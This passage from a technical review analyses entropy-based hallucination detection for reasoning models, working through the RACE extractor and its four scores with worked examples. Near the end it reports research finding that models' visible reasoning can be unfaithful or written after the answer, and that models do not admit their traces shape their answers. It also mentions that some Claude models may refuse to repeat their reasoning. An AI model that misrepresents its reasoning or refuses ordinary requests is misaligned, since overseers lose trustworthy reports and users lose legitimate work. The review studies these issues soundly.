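Joint entropy would not measure correctness even if traces were grouped by meaning to remove differences in wording. Suppose a model sums the numbers from 1 to 100 in three equally likely ways: by pairing them, by using the standard formula or by adding them in blocks of ten. It always gets the correct answer, 5,050, and its joint entropy is 1.58 bits. A second model always uses n(n − 1)/2 instead of n(n + 1)/2 and always gets 4,950, so its joint entropy is zero. The correct model would be rated riskier by this score, even after grouping, because its three methods are different.

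Diverging traces are weaker evidence of hallucination than diverging answers because the trace entropy $H(R \mid Q)$ can be high whether the model is choosing among sound lines of reasoning or among guesses. Whether trace entropy helps in practice depends on which kind of variation is more common in the questions a model gets wrong.

### The question's entropy and the output's surprisal

Like semantic entropy, joint entropy is a score for the question, so it is the same for every output. Surprisal, $-\log_2 p(r,a \mid q)$, is a score for one output, and joint entropy is the average surprisal over the model's output distribution. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) make a similar distinction, using "uncertainty" for a property of the question and "confidence" for a property of one response. They call it problematic to use uncertainty to predict whether a particular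 response is correct, and they found confidence more reliable.

A third kind of score compares a main output with other samples. In the eight-trace example, the simplest version is the probability that a fresh sample gives a different answer:

| Main output | Joint entropy | Surprisal of the output | Surprisal of the answer by any route | Chance that a fresh sample disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
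| Trace leads to X, answer X | 3.25 | 3 | 0.68 | 0.375 |
| Trace leads to Y, answer Y | 3.25 | 3 | 1.42 | 0.625 |
| Undecided trace, answer X | 3.25 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.375 |
| Undecided trace, answer Y | 3.25 | 4 | 1.42 | 0.625 |

Suppose X is correct and we use each score to separate right outputs from wrong ones on this question alone. The joint entropy is the same for every output, so its AUROC is 0.5. The surprisal of the whole output does only slightly better, at 0.57, because a trace that leads to Y is just as probable as one that leads to X. The chance of disagreement has an AUROC of 1, but this would drop to 0 if Y were correct, because it always ranks the majority answer as more likely to be correct.

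Detecting a particular hallucination therefore requires a score that depends on the output being judged and compares outputs by meaning. The surprisal of a raw trace depends on the output, but also on its exact wording. Scores centered on the main output can meet both conditions, and can be computed by comparing its reasoning, as well as its answer, with the samples. Entropy is still useful for finding questions on which a model is unreliable. Most benchmarks use one main output per question, so an entropy score can get a high AUROC on them even though it can't distinguish a right output from a wrong one on the same question.

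The gap between entropy and surprisal narrows for long texts, but only in a limited sense. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) (the title refers to language models) 

shows that when a model generates a long text, the text's surprisal per token is very likely to be close to the average token entropy along that text. Measuring both on a long sampled trace therefore adds little. But the average belongs to that one text and can differ between traces, while the joint entropy is a single number for the question. The result also does not cover a main output written by always taking the most probable token. The surprisal of that token is never higher than the entropy at its position, so such a trace tends to look less surprising than a sampled one.

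Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue for surprisal over entropy. Entropy follows from scoring a prediction by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. They instead score a prediction only by whether the outcome was the one the model considered most likely, so the resulting uncertainty depends only on the probability of the most likely output. They approximate that output by taking the most probable token at each step, and they report that its surprisal matches or outperforms methods that need many samples. They also argue against dividing surprisal by length. Without that division, the score for a whole reasoning trace would depend heavily on the trace's length.

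An output's own probability can add information even when the samples agree. *Label-Confidence-Aware Uncertainty Estimation in Natural Language Generation* (2024) plots output probability and sample consistency for Qwen3-4B on questions that require combining several facts. When the samples were consistent, outputs with lower probability were much more likely to be wrong. Many outputs were still correct even when the samples varied widely, so neither score was sufficient alone.

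### Other information-theoretic accounts

Several other accounts of reasoning traces use entropy or mutual information, but they measure different things. Some stay within the trace. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025) proves that the information a step $S_j$ adds about the model's answer, once all the other steps are known, is at most the entropy of that step given the steps before it:

$$I(S_j; A \mid \text{all other steps}) \le H(S_j \mid S_{<j})$$

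A step that the model always writes the same way therefore adds nothing by this measure. That can justify deleting the step to shorten a trace, but it does not show whether the step is true, because a false step that the model always writes the same way also has zero entropy.

In *InfoDensity*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a drop in average token entropy from one step to the next indicates a correct step. They used traces in which human annotators had marked the first error. Across five models, the AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.53, which is essentially chance. Over whole traces, however, token entropy generally fell further in correct traces than in incorrect ones.

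Another approach tracks the model's uncertainty about its answer during the trace. This uncertainty is $H(A \mid Q)$ before the trace begins, and the entropy of the answer given the question and the trace once the trace is complete. In the eight-trace example, it starts at 0.954 bits, falls to zero on the six decided traces, whether they lead to X or Y, and rises to 1 bit on the two undecided ones. If X is correct, a trace that leads to Y therefore removes all uncertainty while lowering the probability of the correct answer from 0.625 to zero.

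In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) prove that answer entropy can fall without the correct answer becoming more probable. To measure how often the two go together, they sampled continuations from points along each trace for sixteen models and correlated the answer entropy with the surprisal of the correct answer. A positive correlation means that the model tends to assign more probability to the correct answer as it becomes more certain. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the average correlation was 0.80 on grade-school word problems but −0.77 on competition algebra, where the correct answer usually became less probable as the model grew more certain.

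Unfinished traces may explain part of that negative figure. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb et al., 2026), a follow-up with the same models and datasets, limited outputs to 600 tokens and counted any output without a readable answer as a "null" answer. A reasoning model can easily need more than 600 tokens for an algebra problem. If the earlier experiments used the same limit, the model could have appeared increasingly certain of giving no answer.

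The follow-up tracks the probability of every answer as well as the entropy. A model that gives 12 a probability of 0.8 and 18 a probability of 0.2 has an entropy of 0.72 bits, and it has the same entropy if the two probabilities swap. In the experiments, traces with similar entropy curves could favor different answers. The method takes a lot of compute because it samples 16 continuations after every 16 tokens, which comes to about 600 continuations for a 600-token trace. It is not yet known whether the extra detail improves error prediction.

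Other accounts measure information about the correct answer rather than the answer the model gives. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) gives a lower bound on a model's error rate, which rises as the model's internal states carry less information about the correct answer. For example, if there are four equally likely answers and the states carry 1 bit of information out of a possible 2, the bound implies that the model is wrong at least 19% of the time. A model whose states carry full information can still answer wrongly, because the bound is only a minimum.

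Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, apply this idea to individual steps. They estimate $I(Y; X_j \mid X_{j-1})$, where $Y$ is the correct answer and $X_j$ is the model's reasoning up to step $j$. To do this, they train a second model to predict the correct answer from partial reasoning and measure how much its prediction improves after each step. They assume that a correct step makes the correct answer easier to predict and that, once the model reaches a step it cannot perform, later steps add no information about the correct answer.

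In one test, Llama-3-8B calculated 3x, 2y and then 3x + 2y for numbers below 100,000. It got the three steps right 80%, 98% and 42% of the time. The estimated information gain was 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027, so it was lowest at the step the model got wrong most often. A classifier trained to predict whether the final answer would be right gave the same average score at every step, apparently because it could estimate the problem's difficulty from x and y alone.

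The results on competition mathematics were more mixed. On a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps, information gain caught 84% of the incorrect steps, compared with 55% for the classifier, but it also flagged 37% of the correct steps, compared with 18% for the classifier. Overall accuracy was 74% for information gain and 69% for the classifier.

Ton and colleagues' measure can detect a consistent wrong answer that joint entropy misses. In the summation example, the model that always gets 4,950 has zero joint entropy, but its faulty formula should not make the correct answer, 5,050, easier to predict. However, computing the measure requires the correct answer, so it can locate errors on a benchmark but cannot flag a hallucination when the answer is unknown.

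## What changes when the reasoning is reduced to an extracted chain?

Much of the entropy in a raw trace comes from its length and wording, which reveal little about whether the answer is right. One remedy is to cut each trace down to the steps that lead to the answer and compare only those. RACE, the detector that Wang and colleagues built, does this with a second language model, the extractor. It reads the question, the answer and the trace, and writes an extracted chain:

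$$C = f(Q, A, R)$$

The chain is supposed to contain the fewest steps that are still enough to derive the answer.

### Training the extractor

Wang and colleagues made their training examples from 2WikiMultihopQA, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Generate traces.** A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 12,576 questions, always taking the most probable token.
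2. **Summarize.** A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, read each question, trace and answer and wrote six candidate chains. Its prompt told it to ignore irrelevant exploration and backtracking, but to stay faithful to the trace even where the trace was wrong.
3. **Match the answer.** Qwen2.5-32B then answered the question with a candidate chain as its only help. A candidate survived if this answer matched the one the 7B model had given.
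4. **Prefer brevity.** Of the surviving candidates, the researchers took the half with the fewest words, and from that half the chain with the fewest steps.
5. **Check entailment.** An NLI model compared each step of this chain with the original trace. The chain entered the training set only if every step had an entailment score above 0.9.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 2,000 of these examples for two epochs. They used this extractor for every dataset and reasoning model without retraining it.

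The paper's main text describes the third step as a match with the correct answer, but the appendix describes it as a match with the reasoning model's own answer. The appendix version makes more sense for a detector, because the extractor also has to summarize the reasoning behind wrong answers.

The filters catch unsupported additions better than omissions. The entailment filter tests whether the trace supports each step in the chain, but no filter tests whether the chain leaves out something important, and the brevity filter favors chains that leave out more. The answer-match filter is also fairly weak. Some questions, such as whether the directors of two films come from the same country, have yes-or-no answers, so Qwen2.5-32B could match the answer by luck or by using information from its training, even if the chain did not support it.

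A question drops out of the training set if none of its six candidates leads to the answer. The extractor is therefore trained on few if any examples in which the right output would be "these steps do not lead to this answer". Given a trace whose steps don't support its answer, it will probably write a plausible chain anyway.

The worked example in the prompt shows how doubt can disappear during extraction. The question is whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. In the trace, the model is unsure about Wood and considers checking. In the example's summary, one step describes Wood as "likely from the US", and the next states that both men are American.

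### What the new target leaves out

After extraction, RACE aims at $H(C,A \mid Q)$ instead of $H(R,A \mid Q)$. If the extractor is deterministic, the difference between the two has an exact form. The chain adds no uncertainty once the question, answer and trace are known, so

$$H(R,A \mid Q) = H(R,C,A \mid Q) = H(C,A \mid Q) + H(R \mid C,A,Q)$$

Extraction discards the last term, which is the uncertainty about the trace that remains once the question, the chain and the answer are known. This includes differences in wording, which extraction is meant to remove, but also any doubts, detours and abandoned answers that the chain omits. Suppose a model immediately dates an event to 1912 in one trace, while in another it proposes 1915, expresses doubt and then settles on 1912. Both traces can reduce to the single step "The event happened in 1912", although the second gives more reason to suspect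 a hallucination.

If the extractor samples its output, the same trace can produce different chains, which adds a term:

$$H(C,A \mid Q) = H(R,A \mid Q) - H(R \mid C,A,Q) + H(C \mid R,A,Q)$$

The extractor adds uncertainty that is unrelated to the reasoning model. Choosing its most probable token at every step removes this uncertainty. Two traces with the same argument can still lead to chains with different wording, so a detector has to compare chains by meaning.

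With any real deterministic extractor, the joint entropy falls between two limits. If the extractor copied the whole trace, the joint entropy would stay the same. If it kept only the final answer, the joint entropy would drop to $H(A \mid Q)$, which answer-level detectors already estimate.

### What changes when the extractor sees the answer

The data-processing inequality states that processing a text cannot increase the information it carries about something else. If the extractor read only the question $Q$ and the trace $R$, the chain $C$ could therefore carry no more information about the answer $A$ than the trace does: $I(C;A \mid Q) \le I(R;A \mid Q)$. This limit does not apply to RACE, because its extractor also reads the answer and can write a chain that fits the answer better than the original reasoning did.

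In the eight-trace example, four traces are for X, two are for Y and two are undecided. Suppose the four traces for X split evenly between two arguments, and the two for Y share one argument.

An extractor that is not given the answer might produce four equally likely chains: two for X, one for Y, and one that reaches no conclusion. An extractor that is given the answer can avoid the inconclusive chain. When the trace is undecided, it might produce the second chain for X if the answer is X, and the chain for Y if the answer is Y. If those answers are equally likely after an undecided trace, the first chain for X has probability 1/4, while the second chain for X and the chain for Y each have probability 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8.

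| Quantity, in bits | Raw trace | Chain, answer hidden | Chain, answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the reasoning | 3 | 2 | 1.561 |
| Answer entropy | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.954 |
| Answer entropy given the reasoning | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0.954 |
| Joint entropy | 3.25 | 2.25 | 1.561 |

Extracting the chain with the answer hidden removes 1 bit of joint entropy, which is the choice between two traces with the same content, and leaves the mutual information at 0.704 bits. Extracting it with the answer shown removes another 0.689 bits, which is the information about whether the model had reached a conclusion before it answered. Undecided traces then look decided. Every chain now determines its answer, so the mutual information rises to 0.954 bits, the full entropy of the answer.

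Extraction can also change which outputs look risky. With raw traces, an output from an undecided trace has a surprisal of 4 bits, and an output from a decided trace has 3 bits. After extraction, outputs from undecided traces have a surprisal of 1.42 bits, while an output that uses the first argument for X has 2 bits. A guess now looks safer than a sound argument for the same answer, because the extractor has assigned the guess to a more common chain.

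This example is constructed, and the instruction to stay faithful to the trace should discourage RACE's extractor from turning an undecided trace into a decided chain. Finding out how often this happens would require more than detection scores.

### Does extraction improve detection?

Wang and colleagues tested extraction by measuring how strongly the reasoning in the main output contradicts the reasoning in five samples. They computed this score once with raw traces, split at paragraph breaks, and once with extracted chains. The results below are for HotpotQA, with AUROC multiplied by 100, so chance is 50.

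| Reasoning model | Raw traces | Extracted chains |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 61.22 | 74.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | 58.50 | 75.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14B version | 65.56 | 79.81 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 58.10 | 76.76 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.32 | 79.46 |

All five models show large gains, of 13 to 19 points. Adding raw-trace consistency to SINdex, an answer-level score, changed AUROC on HotpotQA by less than one point for each of these models. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, AUROC fell from 71.20 to 63.64 for the 7B model.

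The gains may come from less noise in the reasoning, but there are at least two other possible explanations. One is that NLI models are generally trained on pairs of sentences, so the classifier may perform poorly on a trace of a thousand tokens or more. If so, the raw traces could contain a useful signal that this score does not capture.

The other possibility is that the chains help because they include the answer. The last step of the prompt's worked example restates the final answer, and an extractor trained on such chains will tend to do the same. Two chains with different answers will then contradict each other even if the rest of their reasoning is compatible. For the 7B model, chain consistency scored about the same as the answer-only SINdex (74.50). Deleting the last step from every chain would be a simple way to check how much of the gain comes from the reasoning.

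Fine-tuning the extractor matters much less than having one. On NQ-Open, a set of questions from real search queries, Wang and colleagues compared their extractor with the original Llama-3.1-8B using the same prompt:

| Reasoning model | AUROC, trained | AUROC, untrained | Tokens per chain, trained | Tokens per chain, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 78.61 | 78.32 | 85 | 343 |
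| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | 72.14 | 71.89 | 86 | 341 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14B version | 75.80 | 74.79 | 85 | 334 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 77.81 | 77.31 | 94 | 396 |
| QwQ-32B | 76.30 | 70.62 | 100 | 418 |

For four of the five models, the difference is about a point or less. QwQ-32B is the exception, and it's not clear why, since the training traces all came from the 7B model. Fine-tuning reliably shortens the chains to about a quarter of the length. The longer chains presumably keep more of the trace, yet error detection works nearly as well with them on most models, so the extra text seems to have little effect on this score.

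The number of examples used to train the extractor had even less effect, and 100 were apparently almost enough. For the 14B model on HotpotQA, RACE's AUROC was 79.13 with 100 examples, 79.84 with 1,000, 79.73 with 2,000 and 79.62 with 4,000. With 7,405 questions in the dataset, the standard error of an AUROC near 80 is roughly half a point. The comparison between extractors is more precise than that because they were all tested on the same questions, but the differences could still be mostly noise.

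All of these experiments judge the extractor by the detector's AUROC. They do not measure how often a chain misrepresents its trace.

### Keywords and tokens instead of steps

Other methods reduce the reasoning further and need only one output. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *CoT-UQ*, keep a few keywords from each step and use the probabilities that the model assigned to them. The model writes numbered steps and an answer, picks out the keywords itself, and rates from 1 to 10 how important each keyword was to the answer. Confidence is the average keyword probability, weighted by importance:

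$$c = \frac{\sum_j t_j\, p(w_j)}{\sum_j t_j}$$

Here $t_j$ is the importance of keyword $w_j$, and $p(w_j)$ combines the probabilities of its tokens, for instance by taking their mean or minimum.

In one of their examples, Jack has $100 and Sophia gives him a fifth of her own $100. The model subtracts the $20 instead of adding it, and answers $80. The keywords are "$100", the calculation of $20, and the faulty subtraction, with importance scores of 3, 8 and 10. If their probabilities were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the confidence would be 12.1/21 = 0.58, compared with an unweighted average of 0.67.

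Another example shows why the reasoning tokens are worth using. A model is asked which of two bands has more members and answers The Dream Academy, with each token in the answer having a probability of 1.0. But an earlier step says the band has six members, and the token "6" had a probability of only 0.05. The model was guessing the number, and the answer's probability doesn't reflect this because it is conditional on the guess.

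For Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the lowest token probability in the answer with the keyword version raised AUROC from 56.81 to 70.02 on 2WikiMultihopQA, and from 54.95 to 63.09 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Zhang and Zhang also added the extracted reasoning to a prompt that asks the model whether its answer is true. With this prompt, keywords worked best on questions that combine facts, but on mathematics they could do worse than no reasoning. Complete steps worked better on mathematics, probably because a few isolated numbers mean little without context, but AUROC on GSM8K still reached only 52.60. Zhang and Zhang appear to have chosen the variant for each type of task using the same benchmarks they report, which would make the gains from self-evaluation look somewhat larger than they are.

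Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, go down to at most ten tokens. Their method, UQAC, tries to approximate $p(a \mid q)$, the probability of the answer by any route, from a single trace. It relies on attention weights, the numbers inside a model that control how much each earlier token influences the next one:

1. Start from the tokens of the answer and find up to three earlier tokens that receive the most attention from them.
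2. Repeat the search from those tokens until it finds nothing new in the trace.
3. Keep the ten tokens whose representations in the model are most similar to those of the answer.
4. Swap in alternatives for the kept tokens, one token at a time, if the alternative had a probability above 0.01. Add up the joint probabilities of the answer and each version, about seven versions on average.

Limiting the number of tokens keeps the joint probability from falling toward zero as the reasoning gets longer. Ten tokens with probability 0.99 each still have a joint probability of 0.90. But the sum covers only versions that differ from the original in a single token. If the model would have used a completely different argument on another attempt, the sum misses it and can be far from the true $p(a \mid q)$.

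Across nine models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, UQAC was better at calibration than at ranking. On MATH, a set of competition problems, its AUROC was 69.5, compared with 79.5 for self-consistency with five samples. The probability of the whole response had an AUROC of 79.0, largely because wrong responses were longer, but it was useless as a confidence value because it was close to zero for nearly every response. Its expected calibration error was 50%, compared with 25.8% for UQAC and 15.8% for self-consistency. On BBH, a mixture of reasoning tasks, UQAC had a lower calibration error than self-consistency, 24.2% against 31.6%, but its AUROC was almost 13 points lower.

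When Li and colleagues left out the attention search and selected tokens by similarity alone, average AUROC on three small models fell by only one to two points, though they call the search crucial.

RACE, CoT-UQ and UQAC all use the answer to decide which parts of the reasoning to keep. RACE gives the answer to its extractor, CoT-UQ rates keywords by their importance to the answer, and UQAC starts its search from the answer. All three are therefore likely to drop alternatives that the model considered and rejected. If a guess is kept, CoT-UQ and UQAC also keep its probability, so a number written with probability 0.05 is still treated as a guess. In a RACE chain, the same number looks like an established fact, and only disagreement with other samples can reveal that it was a guess. However, CoT-UQ needs the model's token probabilities and UQAC needs the model's internal states, while RACE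 can work from text alone.

### When the provider has already summarized the trace

Even a method that needs only the text of the reasoning is demanding, because the largest providers do not return the raw traces of their hosted models. According to *Thinking*, part of Anthropic's Claude documentation, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Users can request a summary written by a different model, but the thinking text is empty by default on Claude 5 and later models. OpenAI also hides the raw reasoning of its models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and offers summaries on request. Google does the same for Gemini. All three charge for the full reasoning, even though they hide it.

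Raw traces are still available from models with downloadable weights. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how services that run the company's open models can return the trace, and notes that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this for now. Wang and colleagues got DeepSeek-R1's traces from its official interface, though without token probabilities. Every reasoning model they tested returned its raw trace, so their results may not apply to models that return only a summary.

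A provider's summary of a reasoning trace is already an extraction, made before the detector runs. If RACE received a summary $S$ instead of the trace, its extractor would compute $C = f(Q,A,S)$ and could not recover a doubt that the summary had left out. RACE's entity-omission score, which normally compares the trace with the chain, would have to compare the summary with the chain instead. A random summarizer can also make two similar traces look different, and a user who never sees the traces cannot correct for this.

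These summaries have an advantage over RACE's chains in that they are presumably written without access to the final answer, since both Anthropic and Google can stream a summary before the answer begins. If so, the data-processing inequality holds, and the summary cannot be more informative about the answer than the trace was. The summary may omit signs of doubt, but its reasoning can't be tailored to the answer. Passing the summary and the answer to RACE's extractor would remove this advantage.

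Summaries can also keep material that RACE is designed to drop. Google Cloud's *Thinking* gives an example summary for $x^2 + 4x + 4 = 0$ that includes solutions by factoring, the quadratic formula and completing the square, a check by substitution, and a pair of factors that did not work. OpenAI's sample summary, for a question about the capital of France, is mostly about how brief and charming the reply should be. Comparing several such summaries would partly measure how the planned tone of the reply varies.

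Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer is an unreliable workaround. Anthropic warns that several current Claude models may refuse such requests. An explanation written on request is also new text and may differ from the hidden trace.

### Does the trace contain the reasoning that produced the answer?

Extracting the steps that led to the answer assumes that the trace contains them. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines a faithful trace as one that reflects the intermediate information the model relied on, and notes that a faithful trace can still be incorrect. There is some doubt that reasoning models' traces are faithful, because editing a trace's conclusion often leaves the answer unchanged.

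Models may settle on an answer well before the trace states it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the internal states of nine open models to estimate when they committed to an answer, and compared this with when the answer appeared in the text. The two times often differed, most commonly because the model had already committed and kept writing. An extractor that uses only the text cannot distinguish the steps that produced an answer from a justification written afterwards. It may even select the justification, which is likely to be shorter and tidier than the search that preceded it.

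Other traces contain no reasoning that leads to the answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 incorrect traces from a counting task. In 434 (62%), the visible reasoning gave no way to derive the number that the model returned. Some traces described counting without doing any, some broke off, some contradicted the answer, and in some the model endorsed a number that had appeared before the counting began. Some providers return only a paraphrase of the trace, so the hidden reasoning may have been better than the visible text. RACE's training procedure tends to filter out such cases. An accurate extractor would have to report that no steps lead to the answer. An extractor that supplies plausible steps instead removes one of the clearest signs of an error.

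Even when the whole trace influences the answer, extracting a chain requires deciding which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that most faithfulness tests apply to a model or a complete response, so they do not establish the role of individual steps. CoT-UQ has the model rate the importance of its own keywords, but these ratings may be unreliable. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that reasoning models do not acknowledge that their traces influence their answers.

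A detector can work without faithful traces, as long as inconsistent reasoning is more common when the answer is wrong. But faithfulness affects what the detector's score means. If a model computes its answer first and then generates reasoning to match, comparing chains may only be an indirect way of comparing answers.

A detector with access to a model's internal states could look for unfaithful reasoning directly. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tracks how the content of those states changes from layer to layer as the trace proceeds. Faithful and unfaithful traces followed similar paths overall but differed systematically in ways that depended on the stage of the reasoning. RACE would have to give up its black-box design to use this signal.

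Testing whether an extractor preserves errors would be easier. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) uses iGSM, a set of synthetic grade-school problems in which every quantity and dependency is known, so a program can check a trace and identify why it is invalid. Researchers could run an extractor on those traces and check the chains in the same way to see whether it kept, dropped or corrected each false step. A corrected step would be especially misleading, because the detector would compare reasoning that the model never wrote.

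## How does RACE turn the joint objective into a score, and how well does it work?

RACE, short for Reasoning and Answer Consistency Evaluation, assesses one main output by comparing it with $N$ sampled outputs. After the extractor turns every trace into a chain, RACE computes four scores and adds them up. A higher total means the main answer is more likely to be false. RACE needs only text from the tested model, because all the probabilities and attention weights come from the extractor.

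### The four scores

The chain-consistency score measures how often the sampled chains contradict the main chain. Despite its name, a high value means inconsistent reasoning.

$$S_{CC} = \sum_{j} w_j\, \bar{d}_j, \qquad \bar{d}_j = \frac{d_{1j} + \dots + d_{Nj}}{N}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the probability that sampled chain $C_i$ contradicts step $j$ of the main chain, according to the NLI classifier that SelfCheckGPT uses. The weight $w_j$ is meant to reflect how much the main answer relies on that step. To compute the weights, RACE runs the extractor on the question, the main chain and the main answer. It averages the attention from the answer's tokens to each step's tokens, then rescales these averages to sum to one.

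The answer-uncertainty score, $S_{AA}$, is the SINdex of the sampled answers.

The alignment score is meant to show how well the main chain predicts the sampled answers:

$$S_{CA} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar{H}_M(A_i \mid Q, C_{\text{main}})$$

The extractor $M$ reads the question, the main chain, and then a sampled answer $A_i$. $\bar{H}_M$ is the average entropy of $M$'s next-token predictions over the tokens of $A_i$.

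The entity-omission score is the share of entities in the main trace, such as people and places, that are missing from the main chain:

$$S_{Coh} = \frac{|E_R \setminus E_C|}{|E_R|}$$

Wang and colleagues regard the missing entities as a sign of speculation, and use this score only for reasoning models. The total gives all four scores the same weight:

$$S_{RACE} = S_{CC} + S_{AA} + S_{CA} + S_{Coh}$$

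Suppose someone asks a model which country the architect of Harlow Tower, a fictional building, grew up in. The main chain has two steps: the architect was Anna Berg, and Berg grew up in Norway. Three of the five sampled outputs answer Norway, though one of those three names a different architect. The other two say Berg grew up in Sweden.

| Score | Inputs | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Chain consistency | Step 1 has weight 0.3 and one chain in five contradicts it; step 2 has weight 0.7 and two in five contradict it | 0.34 |
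| Answer uncertainty | Answers split 3 to 2, with identical wording in each group | 0.97 |
| Alignment | After the main chain, the extractor gives Norway 0.95 and Sweden 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Entity omission | The trace names five entities and the chain keeps three | 0.40 |
| Total | | 2.00 |

Now suppose that all five samples answer Norway but each names an architect other than Berg. Every sampled chain contradicts step 1 and none contradicts step 2, so chain consistency is 0.30. Answer uncertainty is zero, and the total falls to 0.99. RACE therefore rates this output as much safer, even though incompatible arguments just happen to reach the same answer. This is the kind of case that motivated the method.

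These totals use bits, but Wang and colleagues write "log" without giving a base. The base matters because only two of the four scores contain logarithms. With natural logarithms, the first total would be 1.61, and answer uncertainty would be a smaller share of it. Changing the base could therefore change how RACE ranks outputs, which could not happen with a true entropy.

### How far the scores are from the entropies

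The target is the joint entropy of chain and answer:

$$H(C,A \mid Q) = H(C \mid Q) + H(A \mid Q) - I(C;A \mid Q)$$

Wang and colleagues approximate the first term with chain consistency, the second with answer uncertainty, and the third, including its minus sign, with alignment. No term in the formula corresponds to entity omission.

Chain consistency is a contradiction rate, so it levels off as the reasoning becomes more varied, while an entropy keeps growing. Suppose the chains fall into groups that contradict each other, group $k$ has probability $p_k$, and the classifier makes no errors. A main chain in group $k$ then has an expected score of $1 - p_k$, and the average over randomly drawn main chains is $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$. Going from two equally likely groups to 16 raises this average from 0.5 to 0.94 and the entropy from 1 bit to 4 bits.

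This departure mostly helps error detection. The entropy is the same for every output to a question, but the contradiction rate is lower when the main chain belongs to a large group. That rate should also be unaffected by harmless variety. For example, three sound ways of adding the numbers from 1 to 100 have an entropy of 1.58 bits, yet they do not contradict each other. But if RACE also uses SelfCheckGPT's formula, which leaves out the neutral class, the classifier could count a chain as a contradiction just because it takes a different route.

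Answer uncertainty is the closest match to its term in the joint objective, although it is based on only five answers and does not depend on the main one. Abdaljalil and colleagues argue that SINdex is never lower than the plain entropy over clusters. Their proof relies on a result for sets of weights with equal sums, but SINdex's adjusted weights can sum to less than one. The claim fails for ten answers in five clusters of two with a similarity of 0.9 within each cluster, where the plain entropy is 2.32 bits and SINdex is 2.23.

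Alignment is the furthest from what it is supposed to estimate. The negative mutual information is

$$-I(C;A \mid Q) = H(A \mid C,Q) - H(A \mid Q)$$

This is zero or negative, whereas a token entropy is zero or positive. The alignment score resembles only $H(A \mid C,Q)$, the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the chain is known. Even if every score measured its entropy perfectly, the first three would therefore add up to

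$$H(C \mid Q) + H(A \mid Q) + H(A \mid C,Q) = H(C,A \mid Q) + H(A \mid Q)$$

This counts answer uncertainty one time too many. In the eight-trace example, with the answer hidden from the extractor, the sum is 2 + 0.954 + 0.25 = 3.204 bits, but the joint entropy is 2.25 bits. Dropping the answer-uncertainty score would correct this, because $H(C \mid Q) + H(A \mid C,Q)$ is already the joint entropy.

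The alignment score also uses the entropy of the extractor's predictions instead of the probability of the answers. In the Harlow Tower example, the prediction after the main chain has an entropy of 0.29 bits whether the sampled answer is Norway or Sweden, so the score would stay the same even if all five samples said Sweden and contradicted the main chain. The average surprise of the sampled answers would show the mismatch. Norway has a surprise of 0.07 bits and Sweden 4.32, so the average would be 1.77 bits for the three-to-two split and 4.32 bits if every sample said Sweden. In longer answers, token entropy can reflect a mismatch indirectly, since an unexpected word may leave the extractor less certain about what comes next.

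The extractor's uncertainty may also be high where the tested model's is low. The conditional entropy should be an average over many chains, with answers sampled after each one, but RACE uses only the main chain and pairs it with answers that followed other traces.

Entity omission is loosely related to $H(R \mid C,A,Q)$, the part of the trace's uncertainty that extraction discards, but it only counts names within a single trace. If a trace considers five candidates and the chain keeps one, the score is high whether the model ruled out the others for good reasons or guessed.

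The total may still rank outputs well, because AUROC depends only on whether wrong outputs score higher than right ones, not on whether the score equals an entropy. The extra answer uncertainty may also help. When the reasoning determines the answer, joint entropy cannot distinguish complete agreement among the sampled answers from a five-to-three split, but joint entropy plus $H(A \mid Q)$ can. The four scores also have partly different sources of error, including an NLI classifier, an embedding model and an entity recognizer, so adding them may cancel some of the noise.

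However, equal weights do not give the scores equal influence, because a score that varies more affects the ranking more. Chain consistency and entity omission lie between 0 and 1, while answer uncertainty can reach 2.32 bits with five samples.

### Results on factual questions

Wang and colleagues tested RACE on seven reasoning models and Qwen2.5-14B, an ordinary instruction-following model, using four question-answering datasets. The models had to answer from memory on TriviaQA (7,993 questions), NQ-Open (1,800) and HotpotQA (7,405), but received a passage containing the answer on SQuAD (5,928). The researchers drew five samples for each main output, which accounts for most of RACE's extra running time. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, compared the main answers with the reference answers, and any answer it did not mark as correct counted as a hallucination. The labels therefore cover only the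 answer, although RACE also scores the reasoning.

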